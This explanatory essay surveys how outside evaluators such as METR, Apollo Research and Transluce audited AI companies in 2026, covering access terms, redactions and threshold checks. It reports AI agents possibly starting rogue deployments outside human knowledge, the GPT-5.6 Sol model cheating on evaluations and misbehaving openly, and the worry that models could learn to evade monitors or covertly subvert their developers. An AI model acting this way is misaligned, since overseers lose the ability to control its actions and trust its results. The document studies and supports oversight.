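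Although these organisations are scarce, they don't have much bargaining power. Developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Evaluators need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can release it without their approval. A law that required an audit before release would shift bargaining power to auditors, but if it took effect before there were enough of them, companies might have to wait or accept poor audits.

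Developers' fear of leaks could make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The rule would require a separate team for every developer if it applied to individuals, and would limit a specialist organisation to one developer if it applied to whole organisations. If that developer also paid the organisation, it could not meet the fee benchmark of 10% to 15%. A ban on sharing confidential information, with penalties for individuals, would protect trade secrets with less harm to independence.

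Brundage and colleagues propose to expand the field through tiered accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities such as security. Organisations could also form consortia or subcontract work outside their expertise. Tiers would let a new organisation start with simple checks, such as comparing the number of running agents with the bill, before taking on a safety case. Established evaluators might write entry requirements that favour themselves, but testing every applicant on the same planted violations would make this harder.

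They also want policymakers to create a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress set up that board in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to inspect accounting firms that audit listed companies. Compulsory fees fund it, and it can fine firms or bar them from such audits. Its AI counterpart would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

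The accounting board's record suggests that accreditation alone would not be enough to ensure sound audits. In 2023, more than two decades after Enron, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the rate across all audits, because the inspectors deliberately pick many riskier ones. But AI auditing lacks the settled rules, large firms and long history that accounting has.

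For continuous audits, the new body could copy Gujarat's back-checks. Each month, another accredited auditor would relabel a random sample of the first auditor's cases, just as a newcomer could relabel a resident evaluator's. If the first auditor had missed far more violations than its peers, the body could replace it with an auditor chosen at random from those with the right skills. Companies would have to let a second outsider see confidential records, and the pool would need at least a few organisations able to do each kind of work.

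## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

For four weeks in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of this pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

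METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined what harmful actions agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

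METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly instead of tying it to public releases. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, so a review at release would miss that period. METR also expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop. It recommended periodic outside assessments across the industry and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists the report as published on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended, so the companies may already have been using newer models by then.

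METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what unpublished information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have left the pilot silently before clearing its own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between companies, partly to keep good relationships with them. An auditor who checks projected limits could not be this discreet, because the public would need to know which company had exceeded a limit.

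### The pledges of September 2026

OpenAI kept more control over METR's next evaluation. In June, METR (2026) tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the text. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on unpublished information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

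The June evaluation also shows what outside tests can't settle. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved openly. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade the monitors. METR argued that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

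In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

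On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, in an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

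Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described what such access should allow. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

Neither pledge settled who would control publication. The Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October METR published proposals that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

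### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the next day that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

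Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are exceptions. CNA reports that METR can't see this material, whereas UA.News describes the three categories as grounds for redaction. METR could still base a conclusion on material that it may read but not publish, but if it can't see a model's architecture, it will have trouble checking for designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

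Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the withheld information.

Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
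| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with Hugging Face. If a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, Anthropic may have withheld approval, so readers need to know an evaluator's tier to interpret its silence.

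Work done under older terms still appeared after the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of another chapter. METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

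### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a different task.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

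- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The value of the third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record means little if the monitors miss most attempts.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and use transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that this covers less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader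 assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. This stage would be more useful for checking limits, because even an excellent test changes little if failing it has no consequences.

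Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "unclear" means that public descriptions leave the point open.

| Evaluator | Access | Contact with employees | Duration | Publication and redaction | Live telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Possible through internal systems |
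| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Unclear | Needs approval | Unlikely |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Approved staff; OpenAI has to know before others talk in substance | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
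| METR at OpenAI | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Records from that run; live feed unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety case documents | Researchers who can provide context | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models | Unlikely |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Will publish some findings | Likely for training runs |

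METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2, the level that requires internal records and staff interviews. It could become AAL-3 if it lasted for years and covered the whole company, including complete logs. Apollo Research also has much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but for four claims rather than a whole company. The Frontier Risk Report, Transluce's six weeks and METR's study of one training run fit better at AAL-1, even though some of their access goes beyond that level. Goodfire's work is hard to place on a scale for audits because OpenAI is its main audience.

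No company has clearly promised an evaluator a permanent telemetry feed. An evaluator with a company laptop may be able to open live records, but continuous auditing also requires someone to check those records on a schedule and compare them with a limit.

### METR's check of a threshold at Anthropic

METR's two reports of 5 November, on how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic, came closest to checking a limit fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it.

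METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. METR also cautioned that the benchmarks use easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

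METR measured an acceleration of 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index, compared with the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported in its document on the Haiku 5.5 model. METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released.

In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

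Evaluators needed the private version of Anthropic's report to see how close the company's estimate of AI's effect on research speed was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the public one, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

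The measurement was still too imprecise to settle the matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the limit is exactly a doubling on this index and the interval keeps the same relative width, METR could rule out a breach only with an estimate below about 1.4, and confirm one only with an estimate above about 2.5. A developer that wanted to be confident of staying below two would have to act at about 1.4, and even Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 was above that.

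METR's verdict also came 113 days after the date it concerned. On METR's fastest trend, the length of task the best models can complete more than doubles in that time. The delay is understandable in a first attempt with unfamiliar data, but a second attempt could be quicker if Anthropic and METR agreed on the index, the baseline and the calculation beforehand. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy and what new precautions it is taking.

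The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which kinds of important evidence were missing. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so readers have to rely on judgements that other experts might dispute.

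### Narrow scope, approved staff and small teams

Critics compare OpenAI's agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi objects that no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, the announced tasks don't include verifying that staff pause an activity when they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes.

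Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. One advantage of a narrow question is that six people can answer it thoroughly in four months. But the company being assessed agreed to each question in advance, so a problem outside those questions could go unexamined even if every report is excellent.

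The restrictions on talking to employees are more troubling. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo Research works with a list of employees OpenAI has approved. Its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

If an engineer who is not on the list noticed that a monitor had failed for a whole weekend, Apollo would hear the details only after OpenAI learned that the engineer wanted to talk. An engineer on the list could explain the failure immediately, but Apollo could publish information from that conversation only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

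OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published error would be unfair to the company. The rule on contacts is harder to defend, because it discourages the people who have something unwelcome to report. METR's proposal for private interviews would avoid this problem.

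None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. Before the Hugging Face attack, different teams saw different warning signs, and someone searching staff messages might have connected them. But messages contain private and legal matters, and they can mislead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. OpenAI could start by giving evaluators access to the channels where staff discuss incidents and alerts.

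METR's team at Anthropic may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

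Krell is right about the volume, because six people could read only a tiny share of even the coding fleet's actions. More staff would help, but the roughly 65 bank examiners at JPMorgan in 2012 still failed to follow up on a breach they knew about. A small team can do valuable work if it examines the most important decisions itself and automates the review of the rest.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

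Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Tomek Korbak as METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

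OpenAI accuses the three safety researchers it fired of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings concerned safety or speaking out.

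The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it.

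In a joint letter of 8 October, they warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use it to end its work with METR or reduce outside auditors' access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled. The company's November agreement with METR shows that it did not end their work together. The agreement is narrower than METR wanted, but the dismissals are not necessarily the reason. Balesni says auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left.

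Employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed have good reason to avoid them all, which could harm the evaluation. OpenAI could give staff written rules on what they may share with each evaluator, and have someone outside the employee's management chain review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. Written rules would also make it easier for the company to prove a real violation.

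### Missing standards and trade secrets

OpenAI defends its terms partly by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards for access or reporting. Both companies are right that nobody has agreed on any. But METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, and Anthropic had already accepted broader terms, so the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms.

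In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditing faces an earlier obstacle, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that safety standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold supports her argument, since METR had unusually good access but the answer still depended on how to interpret the measurements.

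The companies also have serious reasons for secrecy. Reuters reports that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. METR itself thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. McCandlish argues that publishing what drives Anthropic's acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

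That argument is strong for technical methods but weaker for the size of a measured effect or whether a company has crossed its own threshold. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the secrecy is needed for safety. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could judge whether METR's conclusions follow from it, without making the evidence public.

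Secrecy is a particular problem for resource limits because Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about computing power and training. An auditor could still report that a company had used, for example, 83% of its limit for the quarter without revealing the limit. To prove that it had not changed the limit later, the company could combine the limit with a long random code and publish a cryptographic hash of the result at the start of the quarter. The auditor would receive the limit and the code, and could confirm at the end of the quarter that they still matched the hash.
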